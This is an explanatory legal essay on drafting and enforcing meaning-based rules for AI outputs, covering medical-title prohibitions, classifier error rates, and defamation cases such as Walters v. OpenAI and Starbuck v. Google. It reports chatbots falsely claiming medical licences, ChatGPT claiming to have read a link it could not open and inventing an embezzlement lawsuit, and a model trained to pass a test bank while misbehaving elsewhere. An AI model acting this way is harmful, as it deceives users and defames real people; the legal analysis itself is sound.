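# Legal rules about the meaning of AI model outputs: how they are drafted and how compliance is judged

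## What it means for a law to prohibit a meaning

A meaning-based legal rule forbids conveying certain content, whatever words or images are used. Defamation law, which protects people against false and damaging statements about them, is one example. Another is the law against misleading advertising, which a company can break without writing a false sentence if the advertisement as a whole implies something untrue. A wording-based rule forbids listed words, phrases or formats. Legislators and regulators now apply both kinds of rule to the output of AI systems. A company therefore needs to know in advance what its system may not convey, and a court, regulator or auditor needs a way to tell afterwards whether the system conveyed it.

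A prohibition on a chatbot claiming to be a doctor covers a different set of sentences from a list of banned words such as "doctor", "physician" and "M.D." Such a list is still the simplest way to write the prohibition, because software can check a text against it instantly and nobody has to argue about what a sentence meant.

A conversation from a Pennsylvania lawsuit shows how a paraphrase can get past a list of banned words. In May 2026 the state sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create and talk to invented characters. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator told a character called Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired, and asked whether it could assess him for medication. Emilie replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor", which a word list would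 catch. When asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie said it held a licence there and gave a number, PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state. The sentence with the number is the most specific claim in the conversation, but it contains no medical title. Adding "license" to the list would also catch every answer about driving licences, and the list would still miss Emilie's statements that it had gone to medical school in London and had practised for seven years.

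The same list catches sentences that nobody wants to forbid. "I am not a doctor" contains the banned word, and so does "please see a doctor today". A summary of a news story about a medical impostor has to repeat the impostor's claim, and characters in a hospital drama need to say what they do for a living. Content moderators had already met both failures with hate speech. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026), an article on Facebook's moderation policies, describes posts that refer to Jews through coded terms such as "Global Bankers", which a list of slurs misses, and posts that reclaim a slur, which a literal reading of the list would remove.

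The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) uses both kinds of rule. It makes the state's existing restrictions on medical titles enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those terms in its advertising or functionality. A further clause forbids any term, letter or phrase that "indicates or implies" that a licensed human being is providing the advice. The word "implies" makes this clause meaning-based, but it covers only the implication that the provider is human. A chatbot that called itself a licensed AI physician would not imply that a natural person was giving the care, so only the extended title restrictions could apply to it.

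Generated text makes this harder. Every reader of a printed advertisement sees the same text, and a lawyer can check it before it is published. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get a lawful answer once and an unlawful one later. Users with different histories also get different answers. The meaning of many answers depends on the conversation. For example, "Yes, I am" claims a medical licence only if the user has just asked whether the chatbot is a licensed doctor.

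No one can read every output in advance, either. According to the Pennsylvania petition, Character.AI has over twenty million monthly users and over eighteen million user-made characters, and Emilie alone has had about 45,500 interactions. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reported that characters on five other sites gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. The reporter had either picked a ready-made character or typed in a description that produced a doctor. This shows that such outputs are easy to elicit, but not how often they reach people who are not looking for them. Character Technologies has since entered bankruptcy. In October 2026, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) still listed psychologists, therapists and doctors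 among the roles the company's characters claim.

### Rules and standards

Legal theory also distinguishes rules from standards, a distinction that is older than the one between wording and meaning and independent of it. A rule, in this narrow sense, settles in advance what people may not do, while a standard, such as "misleading" or "reasonable", leaves much of that to the person who judges afterwards. A meaning-based rule can take either form, since "rule" in that phrase has its ordinary, wider sense.

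The philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why drafters can never settle every case in advance. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but we can't use a dictionary to settle whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of general words "open texture" and traced it to two human limits. Drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aim is unsettled for the cases they never pictured. If a child brings an electric toy car to the park, someone has to decide how much quiet is worth giving up for the child's pleasure.

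Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in 1958, doubted that a rule clearly applies even to its core cases. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. The same problems arise with chatbots. "I am a licensed physician" belongs to the core of the doctor prohibition, and "I have seen many cases like yours" to its penumbra. If the chatbot writes the first sentence as a line for a character in the user's play, it is equally unclear whether the prohibition should apply, even though the words fall within its core. A word list avoids open texture because a machine can check whether a text contains the string "doctor", but that check doesn't address what the text conveys.

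Which form is better depends partly on cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the difference as one of timing: a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets it after. Rules cost more to create, because someone has to study the conduct and decide the cases in advance. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to work out what the standard will require, and every adjudicator has to work it out again. Write W for the cost of writing and u for the cost of each use. The rule is then cheaper overall once the number of uses exceeds

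(W of the rule − W of the standard) ÷ (u of the standard − u of the rule).

Suppose a detailed rule takes 1,000 hours to write and one minute to apply, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and one hour to apply. After about 915 cases, the rule takes less time overall. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and similar, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. Kaplow added that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, which also favours rules. He also distinguished when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. Both rules and standards can be simple or detailed, so people who complain that a rule catches too much or too little are often objecting to its simplicity.

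Chatbot output fits this scheme awkwardly because its volume favours rules but its variety favours standards. An LLM judge is a large language model used to check whether a text breaks a given requirement. It brings the cost of applying a standard close to that of applying a rule.

### Could machines make the choice unnecessary?

Some years before such judges came into use, Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), predicted that falling costs of this sort would end the old trade-off between rules and standards. In their scheme, the legislature enacts only a goal. Machines translate the goal into a vast catalogue of simple commands for all possible situations, then send a person the command that fits when they face a legal choice. This command, which they call a micro-directive, is as clear as a rule and as sensitive to context as a standard. Their *A Framework for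 the New Personalization of Law* (2019) illustrates the idea with a road junction, where a yield sign is a standard, a stop sign is a clumsy rule, and a traffic light that responds to traffic data comes close to a micro-directive. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a verdict on each answer before the user sees it.

Casey and Niblett add the condition that the lawmaker must state the objective precisely and in advance, with weights for the competing aims, because an algorithm designed only to minimise car accidents would set the speed limit at zero. Similarly, an algorithm designed only to minimise false claims to medical authority would stop the chatbot from discussing medicine or writing the hospital drama. When a law prohibits a meaning, people usually disagree about the objective itself. Prediction makes it easier to apply a decision about what to prohibit, but someone still has to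 make that decision.

Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, raised a different worry about programmes of this kind, which concerns what happens to a standard when it is turned into code. Sheppard's example is the American test for negligence, which compares a person's conduct with what a reasonably prudent person would have done. Lawyers have explained that standard in several ways, including as average conduct, social convention and moral judgement. People who want to automate the test will tend to choose average conduct because it is comparatively easy to compute, even though Sheppard counts it among the fringe readings. Better technology may in time make the mainstream readings practical to compute too. But whatever the technology, a machine that applies the test replaces jurors, which removes a form of public participation in the law. Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*,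 argues more bluntly that automated judging of hard cases would replace adjudication altogether.

Language models have weakened the part of Sheppard's case that concerns programming, because nobody now has to reduce a standard to a formula before giving it to a machine. Keydar and colleagues cite an online tutorial whose prompt tells a model to look for hate speech without defining the term. The model relies instead on what they call "rules by the millions", a huge store of small context-specific rules. Unlike Casey and Niblett's micro-directives, which reach people in time for them to obey, these rules are not communicated to anyone, and even the company that runs the model cannot read them. A written policy may therefore look like a rule but be enforced like a standard. The argument is persuasive about the mechanism, but only measurement can show how far enforcement drifts from the written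 text.

### Four ways to write the rule

A legislature that forbids a meaning must decide how precisely to define it in the law. It can enact a general standard, such as "A provider must not mislead users about its chatbot's professional qualifications." This is easy to write and covers every paraphrase, including unforeseen ones. But companies have to guess what it prohibits, and in the United States the constitutional doctrine against vague laws limits how much guessing a law may require.

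A list of elements breaks the prohibition into conditions that must all hold for an output to violate it. For the doctor rule, these might be that the output states or implies that the speaker holds a medical licence, that the speaker does not hold one, and that a reasonable person in the user's position would take the statement as a real claim. The last condition exempts the hospital drama. Words like "implies" are still open-textured, but two judges who disagree can see which element divides them. The meaning-based clause of the California act is structured roughly this way, though it has no element that deals with fiction.

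A standard with official examples adds cases to its general wording, some that break the rule and some that do not. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended something close to this after Facebook removed a post in Colombia over a slur. As Keydar and colleagues recount, the Board asked Facebook to publish examples from its list of slurs, include words that are harmful only in some contexts, and make clear that the examples were not a complete list. Meta agreed. The last request matters because companies tend to treat examples as the whole rule, which turns the standard back into a word list.

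The remaining form is a test with a pass mark. A regulator sets a collection of questions, known as a test bank, and a maximum share of bad answers. For example, it might allow ten failures on 1,000 prompts that invite the chatbot to claim to have a licence. This is the only form that lets a company check before launch whether it complies. But somebody still has to decide whether each answer breaks the rule, so scoring the test raises the same problem of meaning. A developer can also train a model to do well on the test bank while it still claims to have a licence in other conversations.

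### Whose understanding, how much context, what unit

Any of these forms leaves three questions that the drafter can answer in the text or leave to whoever enforces it.

One question is whose understanding counts. A regular visitor to role-play sites may take Emilie's licence as part of the game, while someone who typed "psychiatry" into the search box because he felt ill may not. The law usually takes a statement to mean what an ordinary reader, a hypothetical reasonable person, would understand by it. Scholars disagree about what a reasonable person is. According to *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), some think the standard describes actual social norms, some think it prescribes better ones, and some combine the two views. The paper quotes Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1932 that reasonable prudence is mostly common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure." If the standard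 describes how people actually read, a survey can show what an output conveyed, and a model that predicts survey answers might do so more cheaply. If it prescribes how people ought to read, survey results are evidence at most.

The meaning of an output also depends on its context. Emilie's profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A defence lawyer could argue that this announced a fiction, and the state could argue that it began the false claim. The investigator also asked for the licence directly, so he partly prompted the character's answer. A judge who considers the whole conversation, the profile, any disclaimer on the page and the user's evident state of mind gets closer to what the exchange conveyed than one who looks only at the last sentence. But this broader review is more expensive and leaves more room for another judge to weigh the same material differently.

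The unit of judgement can matter more than either. The California Legislature made each use of a prohibited term a separate violation. If a service has a million conversations a day and one in 100,000 contains a single such term, it commits ten violations daily. The same service would pass under a rule that judges the pattern of outputs and tolerates a 1 percent failure rate. The Pennsylvania Department of State chose a unit closer to the system. Its petition cites one conversation as evidence that the company practises medicine unlawfully by allowing such a character to talk to the public. If the system is the unit, the company's safeguards are relevant in a way they are not when each term is a separate violation.

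### Counting the errors

No agency can have people read millions of conversations, so enforcement at scale will rely on semantic classifiers, models that sort texts by what they mean. An LLM judge is one kind. To find out how often a classifier errs, auditors compare its output with reference labels, the decisions that human reviewers made on the same texts. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 chatbot answers and find that 50 falsely claim a medical licence. A classifier then sorts the same answers, with these invented results:

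| | Breaks the rule | Does not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all texts that break the rule, here 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations, here 40 of 60, or 67 percent. The false positive rate is the share of compliant texts that the classifier flags, here 20 of 950, or about 2 percent. People often confuse the last two. In this example the classifier flags only about 2 percent of compliant texts, but a third of its flags are wrong, and precision would drop further if violations were rarer.

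The classifier and the reviewers agree on 970 of the 1,000 answers. That 97 percent overstates how well the classifier works, since one that never flagged anything would agree with the reviewers on 950. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the classifier flagged 6 percent of the answers at random and the reviewers flagged 5 percent at random, they would agree on 89.6 percent. The actual agreement is 7.4 points higher, out of a possible 10.4, so kappa is about 0.71. Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between two human reviewers. That figure is worth checking first, because if the reviewers cannot agree on what counts as claiming a licence, a classifier's score against their labels is weak evidence of how well it applies the law.

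Most classifiers let the user set how readily they flag a text. A stricter setting catches more violations but also flags more innocent texts. Keydar and colleagues point out that the right balance depends on how much one values free speech and safety, as well as on how the system performs. For the doctor rule, a false positive may delete a line from somebody's play, and a missed violation may leave a depressed person taking advice from a fake psychiatrist. If a statute forbids the claim but does not specify how much error is tolerable, whoever adjusts the setting makes that choice.

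## Defamation: Walters v. OpenAI and the ordinary reader

Someone who sues for defamation must show what the statement meant to the people who received it, and courts have long had rules for deciding this when the two sides read the same words differently. In May 2025 a Georgia judge applied those rules to a chatbot in *Walters v. OpenAI*, one of the first defamation cases about AI output to reach judgment. OpenAI won, partly because the judge found that no reasonable reader in the recipient's position would have taken the output as fact. If other courts extended that finding to everyone who has seen a warning about AI errors, very little chatbot output could be defamatory.

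### The conversation

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun news site AmmoLand.com and sat on the foundation's board, wanted a summary of the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what he did next, citing the chat logs and his testimony. This is OpenAI's account, but the two sides disagreed mainly about what Riehl believed, and much less about what appeared on his screen.

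Riehl first pasted passages of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation, pasted in a link to the complaint and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents, which was true of the version he was using. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit accusing the foundation's unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of embezzlement. Riehl asked again whether it could read the link, and ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.

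Walters hosts two national radio shows on gun rights and had been Riehl's friend for more than a decade. He had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzling from it. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) says the output also stated that he had spent the foundation's money on himself and altered bank statements to hide it. ChatGPT also produced the complete text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a nonexistent case supposedly brought by Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's founder.

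Throughout the exchange, a line below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The terms of use, which Riehl had accepted twice, carried a similar warning and advised users to check the output. After ChatGPT produced the accusation, Riehl asked about news reports of the case, and it replied that its knowledge stopped in September 2021.

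Riehl searched for the embezzlement story and found nothing. He looked up the case number and found an unrelated case. Then he called Gottlieb, who told him that ChatGPT had made it all up. When Riehl then challenged the output, ChatGPT still described the document as a genuine legal complaint. He never published the story. The next day he and Walters each retyped the prompts word for word, and neither got the accusation again.

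### Meaning, fault and damages

Walters sued in June 2023. In January 2024 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the case continue but contained no reasons. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, finding no factual dispute that needed a trial. She relied on meaning, fault and damages, and treated each as enough to end the case.

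Georgia's test for a statement's meaning is whether readers could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Judge Cason applied the test to "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position". That reader knew from ChatGPT itself that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped before the lawsuit began. The reader had also seen OpenAI's repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced "flat-out fictional responses". *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order, which found that such a reader would not have believed that the output stated actual facts "without attempting to verify it". Dori, a lawyer at Covington, adds that the judge cited expert evidence attributing part of the error to Riehl's prompting and his decision to ignore the warnings. The judge also relied on Riehl's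 own conclusion that the output was false.

To establish fault, a plaintiff must prove at least negligence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains the standard as what a reasonable publisher with the usual skill of the profession would have done. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued that releasing a system known to make things up was negligent in itself. Judge Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for every error however careful it had been. She also found Walters to be a public figure, at least on gun rights. American constitutional law requires public figures to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably false.

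The court also ruled against Walters on damages. He had testified that the output did him no harm, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires before a plaintiff can claim punitive damages.

A trial court's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and Walters would have lost on fault or damages whatever the output meant. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a court would read a similar output that had caused someone to lose customers or a job.

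### How a court decides what a text meant

Courts read the whole text in context. In the English case *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), a tabloid had printed the faces of two soap-opera actors on the bodies of pornographic models, under a lurid headline. The article below explained that the makers of a computer game had used the actors' faces without permission. The House of Lords accepted that some people would look only at the headline and pictures, but held that the ordinary reader reads the article too, and that the article as a whole did not defame the actors.

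In American courts, the judge decides whether the words could reasonably carry the damaging meaning, and the jury decides whether they did. Judge Cason's ruling on meaning therefore implies that no reasonable jury could have sided with Walters. His lawyer argued that the question belonged to a jury and cited *Smith v. Stewart*, a 2008 Georgia appeal about a novel. Under that decision, the label "fiction" does not protect an author if readers could reasonably take the passages as describing the real plaintiff. England used the same division until the Defamation Act 2013 ended the presumption in favour of jury trial. A judge there now usually decides meaning alone, often at an early hearing.

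Only a factual claim can be false, so courts also have to separate fact from opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a newspaper column had implied that a school wrestling coach lied under oath. The US Supreme Court held that a writer cannot turn such an accusation into opinion by adding "I think". According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI suggested early in its own case that its outputs can never really count as fact because they are "probabilistic". But how a sentence was produced doesn't determine what it conveys. The passage about Walters, unlike a weather forecast, stated no probability.

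OpenAI traced its main test to *Pring v. Penthouse*, a 1982 appeal about a magazine story in which a fictional Miss Wyoming made a man levitate, which no reader could take literally. The accusation against Walters, by contrast, was a sober account of financial misconduct in the form of a court document. According to ABA Journal, OpenAI's expert testified that the output contained contradictions and "other red flags". But most of the support for the judge's conclusion came from the earlier replies, the general warnings and Riehl's own knowledge, rather than from the accusation itself.

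A text can also defame by implication even when every sentence in it is true. In *Memphis Publishing v. Nichols* (1978), a Tennessee newspaper reported that a woman had shot Mrs Nichols after finding her own husband at the Nichols home. The paper left out that Mr Nichols and two neighbours were also in the room. The state's supreme court allowed the claim because the omission suggested adultery. Some American courts also require that the publisher appear to have intended or endorsed the implication. This requirement fits language models badly, because an AI summary may suggest a crime by putting two true facts from separate web pages side by side, although nobody at the company chose the arrangement.

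### One meaning or several

Reasonable readers often disagree about an ambiguous sentence, but English defamation law assigns it one meaning, the one the ordinary reader would take from it. Lord Justice Diplock explained this single-meaning rule in *Slim v Daily Telegraph* (1968) and acknowledged that it was artificial. The ordinary reader can read between the lines but is not eager to find scandal. The rule makes trials manageable because the publisher has only one claim to prove true. It can also ignore what a large minority understood. If 40 percent of readers take a sentence as an accusation of fraud and 60 percent as a complaint about poor bookkeeping, a judge who chooses the second meaning disregards how the other 40 percent understood it.

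English judges have refused to extend the rule to a neighbouring branch of law. In *Ajinomoto Sweeteners v Asda* (2010), a supermarket had advertised foods with "no hidden nasties" and listed the sweetener aspartame among the things they did not contain. The trial judge thought that reasonable shoppers could take this either as a claim that aspartame was harmful or as information for people who preferred to avoid it. The claim was for malicious falsehood, which covers false statements that damage a business. The Court of Appeal held that the single-meaning rule did not apply there, so the manufacturer could rely on the damaging reading. (Courts that deal with misleading advertising often use consumer surveys to find out how many people read a claim in each way.)

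German courts treat ambiguous statements differently depending on what the plaintiff asks for. Manfred Stolpe, the premier of Brandenburg, had been a church official before reunification and had dealt with the Stasi, the East German secret police, in that role. In 1996 a political opponent said on television that Stolpe, "as we all know", had served the Stasi for more than twenty years under a code name. The remark could mean that he had agreed to work as an informer, or only that the Stasi had listed him as one in its files. Germany's highest civil court chose the reading that favoured the speaker and rejected Stolpe's request for an injunction. In October 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned that decision.

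It held that before a court punishes a past statement or awards damages for it, the court must rule out, with sound reasons, any reading that would make the statement lawful. Otherwise people would keep quiet for fear that a judge might pick the worst interpretation of what they said. A court can more easily order a speaker not to repeat a statement, because the speaker can rephrase it. One reading that violates the plaintiff's rights and is not far-fetched is enough for such an order, unless the speaker is willing to make the meaning clear.

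Suppose a chatbot writes that Walters "was involved in the foundation's missing funds". This could mean that he took the money or that he investigated the loss. An English judge would choose one meaning for the whole case. A German judge could refuse damages because the innocent reading was still plausible, yet order the company to stop its system from producing the sentence. The company could comply by instructing or filtering its system, though it could not rephrase each future answer by hand, as a politician can. A legislature could divide remedies the same way in other rules that depend on meaning, with fines only for clear violations and orders to correct the system for plausible ones.

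### Whose reading counts

Judge Cason's test combines a hypothetical reader with the circumstances of a real one. Inforrm, a British media-law blog, observed in 2026 that the court did not formally create a "reasonable AI user" but gave great weight to Riehl's familiarity with ChatGPT. Riehl was not a typical reader. Unlike a stranger given the same paragraph, he knew that Walters had never managed the foundation's money, and he had the real complaint at hand.

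The parties disputed even what Riehl believed. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he "knew something was off" as soon as Walters's name appeared. Walters quoted the same deposition, in which Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". Riehl had also asked his business partner, who thought the story could be true. The quotations are compatible, because Riehl could see that the text did not describe the complaint he had asked about and still suspect that it described another lawsuit. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that he had testified to this suspicion. On summary judgment a judge has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the losing side, so the finding that Riehl did not believe the output looks vulnerable.

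It also mixes up understanding with belief. Riehl searched for news of the embezzlement because he had understood the text as an accusation. Someone who checks a rumour before repeating it has also understood it. Whether they believed it matters for how much harm it did.

A Delaware court has since treated the two questions separately. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 outputs from its AI products, including false statements that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, relying on Walters. Judge Adams refused in July 2026 (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Delaware law does not require that the recipient believed the statement, only that a third party would understand it as defamatory. Judge Adams noted that the Georgia court had decided whether a reasonable person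 could have taken the output as fact after the parties had gathered evidence, and the Delaware case had not reached that stage. The decision is narrow. Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes Delaware's requirements for a complaint as unusually permissive.

The choice of reader also affects how anyone can test for compliance. If an output breaks a rule only when its actual recipient believes it, an investigator who already knows the answer is false can never record a violation. The Pennsylvania investigator who obtained Emilie's licence number would be in this position. A law that regulators will enforce through test conversations therefore needs a hypothetical reader, and the drafter should state what that reader knows about the product.

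### What a general disclaimer can do

Supporters of the Georgia ruling say it rewards AI companies for being open about their products' faults, an argument made in a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank. In this case, OpenAI's warnings were accurate, and Riehl did check ChatGPT's output.

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), who supported neither side, had urged the judge not to treat the warnings as decisive. They cited the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that a newspaper cannot print a front-page notice that it sometimes makes mistakes and then accuse people of crimes with impunity. They also cited a Georgia case in which a speaker had said he was "not saying" the plaintiffs were responsible for an atrocious act, but the court still relied on the plain meaning of the accusation. They argued that OpenAI promoted its models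 as accurate, and that ChatGPT had withdrawn its most specific warning when it told Riehl that it could read the document after all. Walters's lawyer compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by admitting that it may not be true.

The critics have the better argument about general warnings. Readers can use a statement such as "this story is fiction" or "I could not open your link" to interpret a particular text, just as readers of the *Charleston* article could use its explanation to interpret the pictures above it. "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information" applies equally to every answer, true or false, so readers can't use it to decide which ones to discount. If that warning stopped false answers from being read as statements of fact, it would do the same to true ones, and nobody would have a reason to use the product for research. If a warning lowered a reader's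 confidence in an accusation from 99 to 95 percent, the reader would still think the accusation was very probably true.

In May 2026, a court in Munich rejected a similar defence in a case about AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that people who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with the word "scam" saw a summary that began by confirming that the company was "known for dubious business practices". The system had confused the publishers with other firms. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judges replied that the overview was a self-contained statement and that nothing in it alerted readers to its unreliability. According to PPC Land's *Munich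 court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation, a first*, the court treated the summary as an independent answer because it organised material from several sources in a way that none of them had.

The Australian university UTS (2026) described the order as a temporary injunction. Google said it would appeal, and the judgment was not final when Connor reported it. The Hamburg Regional Court had already issued a similar order in September 2025, requiring Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the campaign group Campact's funding.

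The Munich and Georgia rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich case concerned people reading a search summary, while the user in the Georgia case had just argued at length with a chatbot about what it could read. Neither court had to decide how a prominent warning beside a single answer affects an ordinary user's understanding of it. Judge Adams also left this question open, because she could not tell which warnings Google had shown to which users.

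Musser and colleagues would consider a company's precautions mainly under fault, by asking whether it designed and supervised its product with reasonable care. Judge Cason in effect counted the warnings twice. They helped her conclude that the output conveyed no facts, and she also listed "robust and recurrent warnings" among her reasons for finding that OpenAI had exercised reasonable care (quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). Only the second use leaves the injured person with a claim against a careless company. Its drawback, noted on Eric Goldman's blog, is that if courts measure care by industry practice, the largest company largely sets its own standard.

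### Which words are the statement

American law generally counts a whole edition of a newspaper as one publication, but chatbot output has no equivalent of an edition because it can vary from one conversation to the next. The accusation against Walters appeared in one conversation, and two attempts to reproduce it failed. Inforrm notes that such variation would also cause problems in England, where a claimant must prove serious harm to reputation and may be unable to show how many people saw each version.

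Some falsehoods, however, recur in different words. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* quotes an AI output in which the company was "currently facing" such a lawsuit. The two versions differ on whether the case had been settled, but both convey that the state had accused the company of deceiving customers. No government had ever sued it. Unlike Riehl, these customers appear to have acted on what they read.

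Starbuck's complaint also identifies outputs by content. Four of its 22 entries, from four different days in August 2025, concern the false claim that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On this approach, the "statement" is the accusation that the different wordings share. Defamation would then be a meaning-based rule in two senses, because courts would look beyond the wording both to determine what each output conveyed and to decide which outputs count as the same violation.

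Somebody then has to decide how generally to state the accusation. A system could escape an order against "Starbuck pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment after shooting a man" by omitting the guilty plea. An order against "Starbuck is a criminal" would cover any crime, including one he might actually commit later. German courts usually read an injunction as covering later statements with the same core content, which prevents evasion by paraphrase but leaves the company to judge which statements share that core. In the Munich case, a wrong guess could bring a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*.

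### After a complaint

A company can act on a falsehood once somebody has reported it. In the Munich case, the publishers sent Google a formal warning, but a search on 10 February 2026 still returned a summary with similar content. Walters did not contact OpenAI before he sued. He argued that a retraction request would have been pointless because OpenAI could not retract in a later session what ChatGPT had told Riehl in an earlier one.

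Starbuck posted publicly about false outputs in 2023, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs in his lawsuit. Judge Adams had not seen the letters, but she held that they might have identified the same accusations and reached the people responsible for the system, who might then have done nothing. If Starbuck can prove that, it would be evidence of actual malice, which Walters could not show.

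Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately biased it against people like him. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constantly producing falsehoods. Judge Adams let both allegations stand for now, because a Delaware complaint needs only to describe something possible. Chatbots can produce false accounts of how they work as easily as false accounts of people, so Google's internal records will be much better evidence than the chatbot's answers. Google also maintains that Starbuck misused its tools to produce the statements, according to *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025).

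Starbuck and Meta settled his earlier lawsuit in August 2025, before any court ruled on what the outputs meant. According to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Meta also hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot. The Google case now moves to the exchange of evidence. His lawyer has conceded that the two people who told Starbuck they had seen false claims about him will probably have to give their names and testify.

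## False advertising: proving what an audience took a message to say

Judges in defamation cases usually read the text themselves to decide what an ordinary reader would understand. Lawyers in advertising cases can also show the message to a few hundred people in its audience and count how many took it to make the disputed claim. American courts and agencies have used both methods for decades. Their arguments about when officials can rely on their own reading apply equally to a chatbot's answers.

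### The net impression

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) drew three elements of deception from earlier cases. The company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead. It must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

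The FTC judges a message by its net impression, the overall meaning its words, pictures and layout convey together. The label on Listerine, for example, said the mouthwash killed germs "by millions on contact", and the next line mentioned colds and sore throats. Neither line said that Listerine cured colds, but the Commission found that the two together conveyed that claim.

The FTC, unlike an English libel judge, accepts that a message can have more than one meaning. If reasonable consumers understand it in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The agency added in a footnote that misleading "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough, though it gave no percentage. Sellers are not liable for every misreading. Bakers outside Denmark can sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark.

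When a company aims a message at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. One of its examples is terminally ill people, who may be especially ready to believe in a cure. For Emilie, the Character.AI psychiatrist, the relevant consumer could therefore be someone looking for psychiatric help rather than a regular role-player.

The FTC also assumes less careful reading than the House of Lords did in *Charleston*. Reasonable consumers may glance only at a headline, so accurate text below it does not always correct a false impression, and fine print often fails too. In one contest case, the Commission accepted the text as a correction because people had to read it to enter. Under this approach, a disclaimer below a chatbot's text box can correct a false impression only to the extent that users notice it and connect it with the answer.

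The FTC presumes that some claims are material, including express claims and claims about health or safety. A false claim to hold a medical licence would easily qualify. The FTC also only has to show that a message is likely to mislead, so it does not need to find anyone who was misled and can rely on an investigator's test conversations.

### Kraft's five ounces of milk

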